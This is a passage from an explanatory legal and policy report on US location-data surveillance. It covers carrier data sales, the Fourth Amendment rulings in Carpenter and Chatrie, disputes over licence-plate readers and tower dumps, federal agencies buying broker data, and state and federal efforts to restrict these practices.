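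The victim must then prove what happened. T-Mobile's own records did not distinguish LocateUrCell's honest requests from the others, so they could not show whether a bail-bond company had looked up a particular customer. Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 people whose credit files wrongly marked them as possible terrorists or criminals could not claim damages, because the credit bureau had not sent those files to anyone during the months the case covered. A customer whose location was sold has a stronger claim, but only with proof of the sale.

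Regulators can act without a victim who knows all this, but their fines don't compensate anyone, and the carriers' fines went to the government. The FCC based those fines on the number of companies that still had access to the data, not the number of people tracked. It set $40,000 for each company for the first day and $2,500 for each later day, then added 75% for T-Mobile and 100% for Sprint. The Supreme Court has now held that such fines aren't binding until the government wins a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, so carriers may be more willing to refuse to pay.

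### Would vetting the buyers have helped?

Sellers of personal data point to uses that most people would support. A bank can check whether a customer's phone is near the cash machine where someone is using their card, and a breakdown service can find a stranded driver. Fortune (2019) noted that AT&T gave up such services too when it promised in 2019 to stop all sales to location wholesalers. Lenders argue that repossessing cars from people who don't pay keeps loans cheaper for those who do. People-search sites can help find witnesses, heirs and lost relatives.

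Some of these services can work with consent. A stranded driver wants to be found, and a bank can ask customers for permission when they open an account. Debt collectors and bounty hunters are a harder case because they need to find people who would refuse, and a tool that can find an unwilling debtor can also find a woman hiding from a violent husband.

The usual answer is to vet buyers and their reasons. In the cases above, that would probably have done little:

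| Case | Would vetting the buyer have stopped it? | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| LocateUrCell and MicroBilt | No, T-Mobile had approved both | Asking the phone's owner before each search |
| Securus | No, Hutcheson was a real deputy | Reading his documents before giving him a location |
| Near | Probably not, the buyer was an ordinary advertising agency | Blocking searches around clinics |
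| Minnesota | Probably not, some sites were free and Hortman's address was public | Taking officials' addresses off every public source |
| American troops | Not if the buyer used a front company | Not collecting the data |

Vetting may look less effective here than it is, because a broker that turns away a stalker doesn't make the news. Nobody outside the industry knows how many buyers brokers reject. But the measures in the last column don't depend on buyers telling the truth.

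Asking the phone's owner for consent before each location lookup would make the lookups useless to bounty hunters, since a fugitive would say no. A reliable consent check is also hard to build. After the Securus story, T-Mobile and the wholesalers tried to develop a better way of confirming customers' consent but could not make it work, so T-Mobile shut down its location-data programme.

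## When do United States courts require a warrant?

American police generally need a warrant to make a company hand over records of where someone's phone has been, even for a couple of hours. The Supreme Court settled this in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Courts still disagree about license-plate readers. Most judges let police look up a car's past movements without a warrant, but Judge Sara Hill ruled the other way in Melisa Kyle's case on October 1. A week later, challenges to plate readers were pending in three federal appeals courts.

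### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures. If police learn something without a search or seizure, they don't need a warrant or even a reason. For most of American history, judges looked for a physical intrusion, such as officers entering a house. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about agents who had secretly recorded a man's phone calls, the Supreme Court added that police also carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

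Police who search for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, though in an emergency they can go ahead without one.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank's records of a customer's cheques in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a man had dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Miller*, the Court reasoned that the customer had taken the risk that the bank would tell the government about his affairs. Companies now hold people's emails, searches and movements, so the same rule would let police obtain far more information about a person without a warrant than it did in the 1970s.

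### From a beeper to phone records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a hidden beeper, a small radio transmitter. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search because the car was in plain view on public roads. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would let police track anyone in the country. The Court replied that different principles might apply if "dragnet type" surveillance ever became possible.

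*United States v. Jones* (2012) was about a satellite tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car for four weeks. Five justices held that this was a search because the police had trespassed on the car. One of the five, Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the other four justices on a broader reason, that long tracking of this kind invades privacy even on public roads. Samuel Alito wrote that society had never expected police to be able to secretly record every movement of someone's car for a very long period. He later dissented in both of the Court's major cases on phone location.

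In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone records without a warrant. The records logged his location 101 times a day on average, though only to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and that the carrier keeps records on everyone, so police can look back at the movements of a person they did not suspect at the time. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. It left open whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant, and did not rule on ordinary security cameras.

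In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, applied *Carpenter* to aerial cameras. Baltimore's police had hired a company in 2020 to fly planes over the city by day, photographing most of it about once a second. People and cars appeared as dots, and the tracks broke off each night when the planes stopped flying. The court still ruled that looking through the pictures was a search, reasoning that police could work out who many of the dots were, for example from the house a dot left in the morning.

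The Baltimore pictures showed only outdoor activity and, like plate-reader records, had gaps. The Baltimore ruling binds federal trial judges in Virginia, including Mark Davis, who decided the Norfolk case.

### *Chatrie v. United States*

The man who robbed the credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019 left with $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which demands data on every device in a given area during a given time. It was addressed to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could tell which floor of a building it was on. Google answered in three steps:

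| Step | What Google handed over | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

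Six of the nine justices agreed that police had carried out a search. Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for five of them, and Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons.

The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that Location History lets police pick a place and see who was there. She also rejected any minimum, because an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Police choose their two hours from a database of all a person's movements, so a short request does little to limit their power. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon, then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.?

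The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the service on. Kagan pointed out that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not mention how often Google would record their location or that police might get the data. She added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, involves opting in to something, so if opting in ended Fourth Amendment protection, almost nothing people do on their phones would be protected.

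Gorsuch would abandon the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution and leaves judges to guess what the public expects. He would instead ask whether police had searched something that belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment covers a person's "effects", which meant personal property when the amendment was adopted. Google's terms called Location History the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. For Gorsuch, Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet.

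Alito first objected in his dissent that the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie, because the lower courts had already allowed the evidence in for another reason. He then compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips for its own business. In the nineteenth century, he argued, a grand jury could have demanded that record, and the customer would have had no Fourth Amendment objection. He would have limited *Carpenter* to records that cover a long period and that people cannot avoid creating. Amy Coney Barrett joined only his argument that Chatrie should lose under the Court's existing precedents, including *Carpenter*, which she accepts. She did not object to the Court's hearing the case, and wrote separately that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

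Alito's strongest point is his question about where the new protection ends. Under *Miller*, police can still get bank records without a warrant, even though those records can show which clinics and churches a person pays. He also asked about Amazon purchases and Google searches. Kagan's holding covers only phone location, but her reasoning, that the data is revealing and that users don't truly share it, seems to apply about equally well to search history. Lower courts will have to decide how far that reasoning extends.

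The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which must consider each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the last two steps were unlawful, because police rather than a judge chose which phones to examine further. The police first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

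The answer will matter less for Google now, because the company moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer respond to geofence warrants. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received them. The Court did not address whether police may buy similar data from a broker.

### Does the reasoning cover plate readers?

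The argument for requiring a warrant rests on three claims:

1. Drivers can reasonably expect that police do not have a record of their movements over time, even on public roads.
2. A plate-reader database amounts to such a record.
3. Drivers have not given up their privacy by sharing data with a company.

If all three are true, looking up a car's history is a search.

Opponents of a warrant rule answer the claim about public roads with *Knotts*, which the Court has never overruled. Kagan said *Knotts* did not help the government in *Chatrie* because the beeper was crude and followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes into people's homes. The first reason helps drivers, since a national database of plate photographs is far less crude than a beeper. But plate readers also record cars only outdoors, so in that respect they are closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than phones are.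 Drivers' best reply is *Jones*, where the tracker was also on a car and five justices still thought the length of the tracking made it a search.

The claim that the database amounts to a record of someone's movements is harder to establish. Phones produce far more data than plate readers:

| Record | Average sightings a day | How closely it places a person | Covers time indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
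| Carpenter's phone records | 101 | Within an eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Yes |
| Google Location History | 720 | Within about 20 metres | Yes |
| Plate records of Kyle's car | About 1.7 | At a particular camera | No |

Flock Safety makes the same point, describing its records as still images from fixed places rather than a continuous log. An advocate for drivers might cite Kagan's rug to argue that an officer who gets only a little information has still carried out a search. But seeing the rug counts as a search because it is inside a house, where the Fourth Amendment covers whatever police find. Drivers first have to show that their travel on public roads has similar protection.

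Kagan's point about databases is more useful to them. She judged Location History by everything police could have looked up, not by the two hours they asked for. By that standard, the 50 sightings of Kyle matter less than what the network could reveal about any driver. Whether police need a warrant would then depend on the place. In Norfolk, the drivers' expert estimated that the cameras would photograph nearly four in five trips, while a rural county with three cameras could reveal very little. A rule based on how many cameras an area has would leave officers unsure whether they need a warrant, the same objection Kagan raised to a time limit. Requiring a warrant for every historical search would be simpler, but it would also cover towns where the cameras reveal almost nothing.

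Drivers have the strongest case against the claim that they voluntarily share their data. Chatrie agreed to Google's terms, but a driver has no account with Flock and cannot opt out, because state law requires a plate. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* goes further, arguing that a company hired by a city to run its cameras acts as the government's agent, so the government itself is collecting the data. If so, the third-party doctrine would not apply to city cameras. The agency argument is weaker for cameras that a shopping centre bought for its own purposes. The government can also avoid relying on the doctrine by arguing that number plates exist to be read and that anyone on the road can read them.

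Even if Hill's view prevails, it may not affect hot-list alerts, which don't depend on an archive of past movements.

Gorsuch's approach would probably not help drivers in the Supreme Court, because they cannot edit or delete Flock's photographs and do not appear to own them. Drivers would probably need all five justices in the *Chatrie* majority, including Kagan, unless they could persuade a dissenter. Alito may be the most likely to join them, because he objected in *Chatrie* that two hours was brief, and in *Jones* he thought four weeks of tracking a car was too long.

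### How judges have ruled on plate readers

On January 27, 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, Judge Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, holding that the cameras did not capture the whole of the two drivers' movements. He had let the case go ahead a year earlier because the drivers had plausibly alleged dragnet surveillance. He accepted that plate readers could one day become too intrusive, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". He also thought states and cities should have room to try new policing methods, with courts as a "backstop".

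Other judges have been similarly cautious. In 2025 a man charged with robbery asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio to exclude plate-reader evidence. In that case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge J. Philip Calabrese called the question "close and difficult". He accepted that such surveillance could become unconstitutional at some point, then asked, "But when?" MacLean and Zwillinger's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois relied on *Knotts* to reject a challenge to the state police's network in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*. It groups the Ohio decision with *Scholl*.

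On March 17, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Porter* that using a plate reader to locate a man's vehicle was not a search. Officers had stopped him and found a pistol with a device that turned it into a machine gun. He petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision.

Hill's ruling for Kyle therefore broke with nearly every federal court that had considered the question, as she acknowledged. Press accounts differ about what happened before the stop. Smalley wrote that the deputy, Freddie Alaniz, saw Kyle change lanes without signalling and then searched for her plate. In Hill's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026), Alaniz first pulled out to follow the car "for no apparent reason" except its California plate. He also ran the plate through Flock. Reason reported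 that he gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the purpose of the search before he had seen any violation. He then stopped Kyle, giving the lane change as the reason, and kept checking the databases while he questioned her about her travels.

Neither sequence of events would have given Alaniz probable cause to examine a month of her journeys, since failing to signal is not evidence of smuggling. But the search looks worse in Hill's version, because Alaniz had nothing to investigate when he started it.

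According to MacLean and Zwillinger, Hill suppressed the evidence because Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop and because his searches of two plate-reader databases were unconstitutional. An appeals court could uphold her decision based on the stop alone, without ruling on plate readers. Oklahoma authorities had not said by October 7 whether they would appeal, though Flock expected an appeal and a reversal.

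Hill accepted that plate records are less precise and less complete than phone records, but she objected to a system that collects everyone's whereabouts over a long period and lets police use them "for any purpose whenever convenient". MacLean and Zwillinger note that the search in her case covered 30 days and several states and returned more than 50 sightings, and that a more limited search might come out differently. Under Flock's new seven-day standard, a similar search would have returned about 12 sightings. *Chatrie* suggests that the smaller number shouldn't matter if the database as a whole is the problem, but Hill did not have to decide that.

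In late November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to follow Hill's decision. A defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had cited it in asking him to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis called a plate record a "snapshot" and wrote that the system collects nothing unless a person drives past a camera (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He also declined to speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future. His refusal to speculate answers Hill's comparison of a growing camera network to a fleet of drones hovering over a city, but not her main point, which was about 50 sightings that police already had.

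State courts have heard similar arguments. In *Commonwealth v. Bell* (2024), a robbery case, a Norfolk trial judge found a reasonable expectation of privacy in Flock records. An investigator had linked a minivan's plate to the defendant's wife and insisted that he needed no warrant. Another Norfolk ruling required a warrant and suppressed a man's statements to police about his route. The state appealed, according to the Court of Appeals of Virginia's opinion in *Commonwealth v. Church* (2025). In California, a judge threw out a suit against San Jose's plate readers the day after Hill's ruling. That suit relied on the state constitution, which can protect privacy more strongly than the federal one, so the outcome is a setback for opponents of the cameras, though it doesn't decide the Fourth Amendment question.

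Tokson argues that recent federal and state cases show that plate readers are unconstitutional. The great majority of rulings still go against him. But many of them, including those in Norfolk and the Fifth Circuit, deserve less weight because they came before *Chatrie*, when judges could still hold that obtaining a short or partial location record was not a search. Lewis's decision, which came after *Chatrie*, is better evidence that the question remains unsettled.

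As of October 8, 2026, the Norfolk case was on appeal in the Fourth Circuit and the Illinois case in the Seventh. Another plate-reader case, *United States v. Brownlee*, was before the Fifth Circuit. The Fourth Circuit's decision may be the most informative, because its judges must explain whether and how Norfolk's cameras differ from Baltimore's planes. If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take a case.

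### Tower dumps and the limits of a warrant

Judges in the plate-reader cases are deciding whether police need a warrant, but the dispute over tower dumps, the records of every phone that used certain cell towers, is about whether any warrant would be enough. Federal investigators in Mississippi applied for warrants for tower dumps, and a magistrate judge refused. In August 2026 Judge Carlton Reeves upheld the refusal and declared tower dumps "per se unconstitutional", meaning that no judge could approve one. Court Watch reported that he cited *Chatrie* thirteen times.

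Reeves treated a tower dump as a general warrant, an order that lets officers search widely without naming a suspect. The Fourth Amendment was written to prohibit such orders. His ruling goes further than *Chatrie*, in which the Court held only that obtaining location data is a search. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind him, had already ruled in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants.

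The disagreement is about what police must have probable cause to believe. In *Chatrie* the government argued that it was enough to expect Google's database to contain information that would help solve the crime. After a robbery in a city, a phone company's records nearly always contain such information. If police need a reason to suspect each person whose records they see, no tower dump could qualify, because police use tower dumps when they don't know whom to suspect.

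The government's view would let a judge approve a search of thousands of innocent people's records for any serious crime, while Reeves's would bar such a search even for a murder with no other leads. As a compromise, a judge could allow a narrow first search without names and require police to come back with reasons before learning more about any phone. Jackson's criticism of the *Chatrie* warrant suggests this approach.

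### Why illegally obtained evidence can stay in

When police violate the Fourth Amendment, courts may exclude what they found, as Hill did. But under the good-faith exception, evidence can stay in if the officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The Supreme Court created the exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984) for officers who rely on a warrant later found invalid. It does not apply if the application was knowingly or recklessly false, if the judge approved it without real scrutiny, or if it was so obviously defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Court extended the exception to officers who follow binding appeals-court rulings that a later decision overturns.

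Chatrie may therefore have won an important ruling that does not help his own case. The first judge to hear it found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but let the evidence in because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. That evidence may include a gun, nearly $100,000 in cash and a confession. Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting it excluded at virtually zero, and Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to look at the question again. Alito is probably right, since the police had asked a magistrate for permission before the Supreme Court had given any guidance on such warrants.

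The exception is harder to use when an officer searches a database without a warrant, as Alaniz did. But an officer in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi who looked up a plate after March 2026 could cite the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Porter*, and courts might admit the evidence even if the Supreme Court later sided with Hill.

Excluding evidence also does not help people whom police never charge. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, the Norfolk drivers, instead asked for a court order against the city, and the good-faith exception is no defence against such an order. Norfolk argued that they had suffered no injury because no officer had ever looked them up. Davis disagreed and held that they could challenge the photographing and storage of their plates, but he went on to rule against them.

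## May agencies buy data instead of getting a warrant?

No American court has squarely decided whether police may buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned orders that forced a company to hand over records. A broker sells by choice, and federal agencies rely on that difference to buy phone locations without asking a judge. *Chatrie* has made their position harder to defend, but a test case could take years, because people rarely find out that an agency bought their data.

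Officials call such data commercially available information. CalPrivacy (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) defines it as data "sold, leased, or licensed to the general public or government entities". Under that definition, data can count as commercially available even if only governments can buy it.

### Paying and compelling

The government argues that it can buy data without a warrant because a purchase compels no one. Police may listen to a witness who volunteers information, and they may pay an informant for it. In *United States v. White* (1971), the Supreme Court let agents listen through an informant's hidden transmitter because anyone who confides in another person takes the risk that the listener will talk. On this view, a broker who sells data is also a willing informant.

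The government can also argue that any buyer could get the same data. Police don't need a warrant to search rubbish left at the kerb (*California v. Greenwood*, 1988) or to look into a back garden from a plane (*California v. Ciraolo*, 1986), since any member of the public could do the same. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, similarly argues that the FBI should use data that is on sale, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026).

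Critics reply that the privacy interest belongs to the person in the records, so the seller cannot give it away. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk willingly let police into a guest's room, and the Supreme Court held that the clerk had no power to give up the guest's rights. Paying the clerk would presumably not have changed the result. A search also does not require compulsion. The Court found a search when agents bugged the phone booth in *Katz* and when federal agents pointed a heat detector at a house in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), though nobody ordered a company to do anything in either case.

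The hotel comparison has a weakness, because a guest has the use of the room for the night, while a broker can say it owns its files. The critics therefore need to show that people keep an interest in records a company made about them.

The claim that anyone could buy this data is only partly true. A bounty hunter got a phone's location for $300, and an advertising agency bought data on visits to abortion clinics. But Webloc is a police product, and Gravy Analytics ran Venntel for government customers. According to EPIC (2026), former CIA deputy director Michael Morell has said that such data would have been top secret if the agency had collected it by traditional methods. A rubbish bag left at the kerb is therefore a poor comparison for this data.

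### What *Chatrie* does to the arguments

*Chatrie* did not involve a purchase of data, and none of the five opinions discusses purchases. Justice Kagan's wording in the Supreme Court's opinion helps both sides a little. She wrote early on that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data, and later that they conduct a search when they "acquire" it. A buyer acquires data without demanding it. Her choice of verb proves little because no one had argued about purchases, so her reasons are a better guide.

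She was worried that police could pick any few hours they liked from a database of everyone's movements. A subscription to a location product gives an agency much the same power. Webloc, for example, kept three years of history. She also reasoned that people do not truly share their location with a company just by using its service. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that this applies even more strongly to a torch or prayer app that quietly passes its users' locations to brokers. They see no reason why paying the company should change that conclusion.

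The table compares the data in *Chatrie* with what brokers sell.

| | Google's Location History | Brokers' location data |
|---|---|---|
| Points per phone per day | About 720 | About 17 on average, by Gravy's figures |
| Precision | About 20 metres | From a few metres to a guess at the city |
| What users knew | The prompt did not mention police | Some consent screens did not mention brokers or government buyers |
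| Control | Users could see, edit and delete it | Most users don't know which brokers have it |
| Who approves a search | A magistrate | The agency itself |

Brokers' data is usually sparser, but that doesn't help the government much, because Kagan refused to make protection depend on the quantity of data.

Consent is the government's best remaining argument. The law firm ZwillGen notes that *Chatrie* did not settle when people have truly shared their data, or what kind of consent would let a company make money from it. If an app plainly told users that it sold their movements to brokers and police, a judge might find that those who agreed had accepted the risk. But a broker's database mixes data from thousands of apps, and an agency searching it can't tell which phone owners understood what they agreed to. Kagan also rejected an app-by-app approach to the Fourth Amendment.

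ICE also claims that buying data tied to advertising identifiers, without phone numbers, raises no Fourth Amendment problem. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious, because buyers can work out whose phone the data came from. *Chatrie* also weakens the argument, because Kagan treated all three of Google's steps as part of the search, even though Google withheld names until the last one.

Under Justice Gorsuch's approach, an agency that looked through purchased data would be searching it, but a defendant would first have to show that the data was his property. Okello Chatrie could rely on Google's terms for that, but most people in a broker's files have no agreement with the broker. Justice Alito, in dissent, complained that police would now need a warrant whenever they got a phone's location from someone other than its owner. Taken literally, his description would include purchases. But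 dissenters tend to describe a ruling broadly in order to criticise it, so lower courts may give his description little weight.

The critics have the stronger case on phone locations, but their argument doesn't extend to everything brokers sell. Buying data avoids a warrant only if the agency would otherwise have needed one. Police can still demand bank records without a warrant under *Miller*, and the same is probably true of most of the names and addresses that ICE plans to buy from LexisNexis. A ruling against location purchases therefore probably wouldn't stop those purchases.

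Courts would also have to decide what a warrant for purchased data should cover. A judge could hardly approve a year's subscription to data on 500 million devices, since a warrant must describe what police will search. Requiring a warrant for each search of the data would be more workable. A search for every phone near a crime would still face the same objection as a geofence warrant, that police have no reason to suspect most of the people in the results.

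### What agencies admit

On March 18, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to promise that the bureau would not buy Americans' location data. Patel did not make that promise and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the FBI does "purchase commercially available information", that this is consistent with the Constitution and federal law, and that it has produced valuable intelligence, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). FedScoop reported that the bureau uses the data in law-enforcement operations.

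His quoted answer does not contain the word "location". Many reports treated it as an admission that the FBI buys location data, which is a reasonable inference from the question. Nott, in *The Constitution for Sale*, writes that Patel confirmed the bureau had resumed bulk purchases, while Techdirt presents them as never having stopped. "Resumed" fits better with the account of Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, who told senators in March 2023 that the FBI had bought such data in the past for a pilot project and was no longer doing so. Neither director said how many people's records the bureau had bought.

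Techdirt lists CBP, ICE, the Secret Service, the tax authority and the federal prison service as other buyers. In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken privacy policies when buying phone location data and had used it without first writing adequate rules. Agencies were also paying for private records before the broker market existed. Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data* cites a 2016 inspector general's report on how the Drug Enforcement Administration paid confidential sources inside companies and other government agencies for people's information.

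*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) found that most agencies had concluded that buying data was a valid way around the Constitution's limits, but that some thought the Fourth Amendment applied. This disagreement makes it hard for an agency to claim that the answer is obvious.

Intelligence agencies now disclose more than police do about the commercial data they acquire. In January 2022 a panel gave the Director of National Intelligence a report on such data (ODNI, 2022). It recommended that agencies catalogue what they were acquiring, which suggests that nobody had a complete list. The public saw the report only after EPIC sued for it. According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a policy for the intelligence agencies, amended in February 2025, requires reports to Congress every year and public reports every two years.

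The first public report on data buying by intelligence agencies came out in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, writes that it gives new figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some of what they spend. He argues that the report has widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and that Congress should require police agencies to publish the same kind of information. The FBI does both intelligence and law enforcement work, so rules for its intelligence staff may not cover data that its agents use to investigate a robbery.

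The secrecy also protects purchases from legal challenge. To ask a court to exclude purchased data, a defendant has to know that the government used it in the case. Kyle Olson, for example, learned only after his prosecution began that a federal team had examined his finances.

### A gap in a 1986 law

In defending the FBI's purchases, Patel cited the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part of it forbids companies that provide communications or remote computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, with exceptions such as emergencies. That part also lets them give the records, but not the contents of messages, to anyone other than a government agency.

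The Act usually does not cover data brokers. It forbids an email provider from selling customer records directly to the FBI, but the provider can sell them to a broker, which can then sell them to the FBI. Many apps that collect location data, such as games, may fall outside the Act altogether. Patel may be right that the purchases comply with the Act, but only because Congress wrote it before this market existed. McKenna's 2023 commentary, *Why US agencies buy personal info*, describes the law as largely silent on agencies' purchases.

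The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Wyden and the Republican senator Rand Paul introduced in 2021, would close the gap. As Common Dreams describes it, the bill would stop agencies from buying data from companies if they would ordinarily need a warrant to get it directly. On that description, *Chatrie* has widened the bill's reach, because police now need a warrant for even an hour of phone location data.

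The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden White House opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could go on buying data that American agencies could not. That is a fair complaint, but it is also a reason to restrict the other buyers, and the Justice Department has limited bulk sales to China, Russia and some other countries since April 2025. Government agencies can also use the data to arrest people, which advertisers cannot do.

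A broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would also require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying personal information. Wyden and Republican senator Mike Lee introduced it, and Republican Warren Davidson backs it in the House. According to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*, Wyden called the FBI's purchases "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and said they were especially dangerous now that AI can comb through the data.

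Reformers have tried to attach these ideas to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because that power expires unless Congress acts. Section 702 lets the National Security Agency collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. The FBI can then search these communications for an American's messages and read them without a warrant, as Techdirt explains. As in the dispute over data brokers, the government already has the data, and the question is whether it needs a judge's permission to look someone up.

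In April 2024 a House amendment requiring warrants for such searches failed on a 212-212 tie, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. In June 2026 Congress was again debating renewal, with a June 12 deadline. Two months later, EPIC and other groups were still urging Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. According to EPIC, they also asked Thomson Reuters to stop selling CLEAR, its database for investigators, to federal law enforcement.

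### Limits on the sellers

Lawmakers and regulators can also restrict the companies that collect and sell the data. Phone carriers face the strictest federal rule. The Communications Act requires them to protect customers' information and get express consent before disclosing a phone's location. The Federal Communications Commission used that law to fine the carriers whose data had reached bounty hunters and a deputy who misused it.

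One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine in 2025 because the company had not had a jury trial, while two others upheld the fines against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. The Supreme Court settled the split in June 2026 by upholding the commission's power to fine carriers. The ruling changes nothing for apps and data brokers, which the rule doesn't cover.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against data brokers one company at a time. Its order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel bans sales of data about sensitive places, with exceptions for some national-security and law-enforcement uses. Because Venntel's customers were government agencies, these exceptions matter more than they would for an ordinary advertising firm.

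Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and they can include their phone's advertising identifier. Brokers had to start carrying out the requests on August 1 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The system doesn't apply to unregistered brokers, public records, or data that federal credit and financial privacy laws already cover, which probably includes credit headers. It also can't remove copies that agencies have already bought.

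Other states restrict data sales directly. Maryland was the first of the five whose laws Alajaji describes, passing a 2024 statute that bans selling sensitive data, including precise location. In August 2026, privacy advocates asked Maryland to investigate brokers that they allege are breaking the law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, NPR).

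The complaint will test whether such a law can stop sales to the government as well as to advertisers. State privacy laws commonly let companies cooperate with police investigations, and brokers may claim that exception. It would fit a broker that answered a detective's question about a particular crime, but a subscription that lets officers search everyone's data at any time is much harder to describe as cooperation with an investigation.

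Companies that supply AI tools could limit how agencies use them by contract. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool it could use on Americans. A contract that banned only illegal surveillance would do little about purchased data, because agencies maintain that buying it is legal. A useful clause would have to mention purchased data about Americans specifically. The developer would also need a way to learn how the agency was using its model, which is difficult when the work is classified.

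## What do state and city rules on plate readers achieve?

Rules that make police delete plate records quickly prevent the most misuse, because nobody can search a deleted record. Most other rules let police keep the records but limit what they may do with them, and those rules have often failed. At least 28 states have some law on plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State* (2026), which relies on a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Some of these laws do very little, such as the one in Kansas, which only exempts plate data from public-records requests.

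### Deleting the records

New Hampshire police must destroy each plate record within three minutes and may not transmit it, under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*. They may keep a record longer if, for example, it led to an arrest or a citation, or identified a car in a missing-person broadcast. Three minutes is long enough to check a plate against a hot list, so police can still catch stolen cars, but they can't look up where anyone drove last week. The law also lets police look for cars near a recent crime, but this is of little use because most of the records would be gone before a victim had finished reporting the crime.

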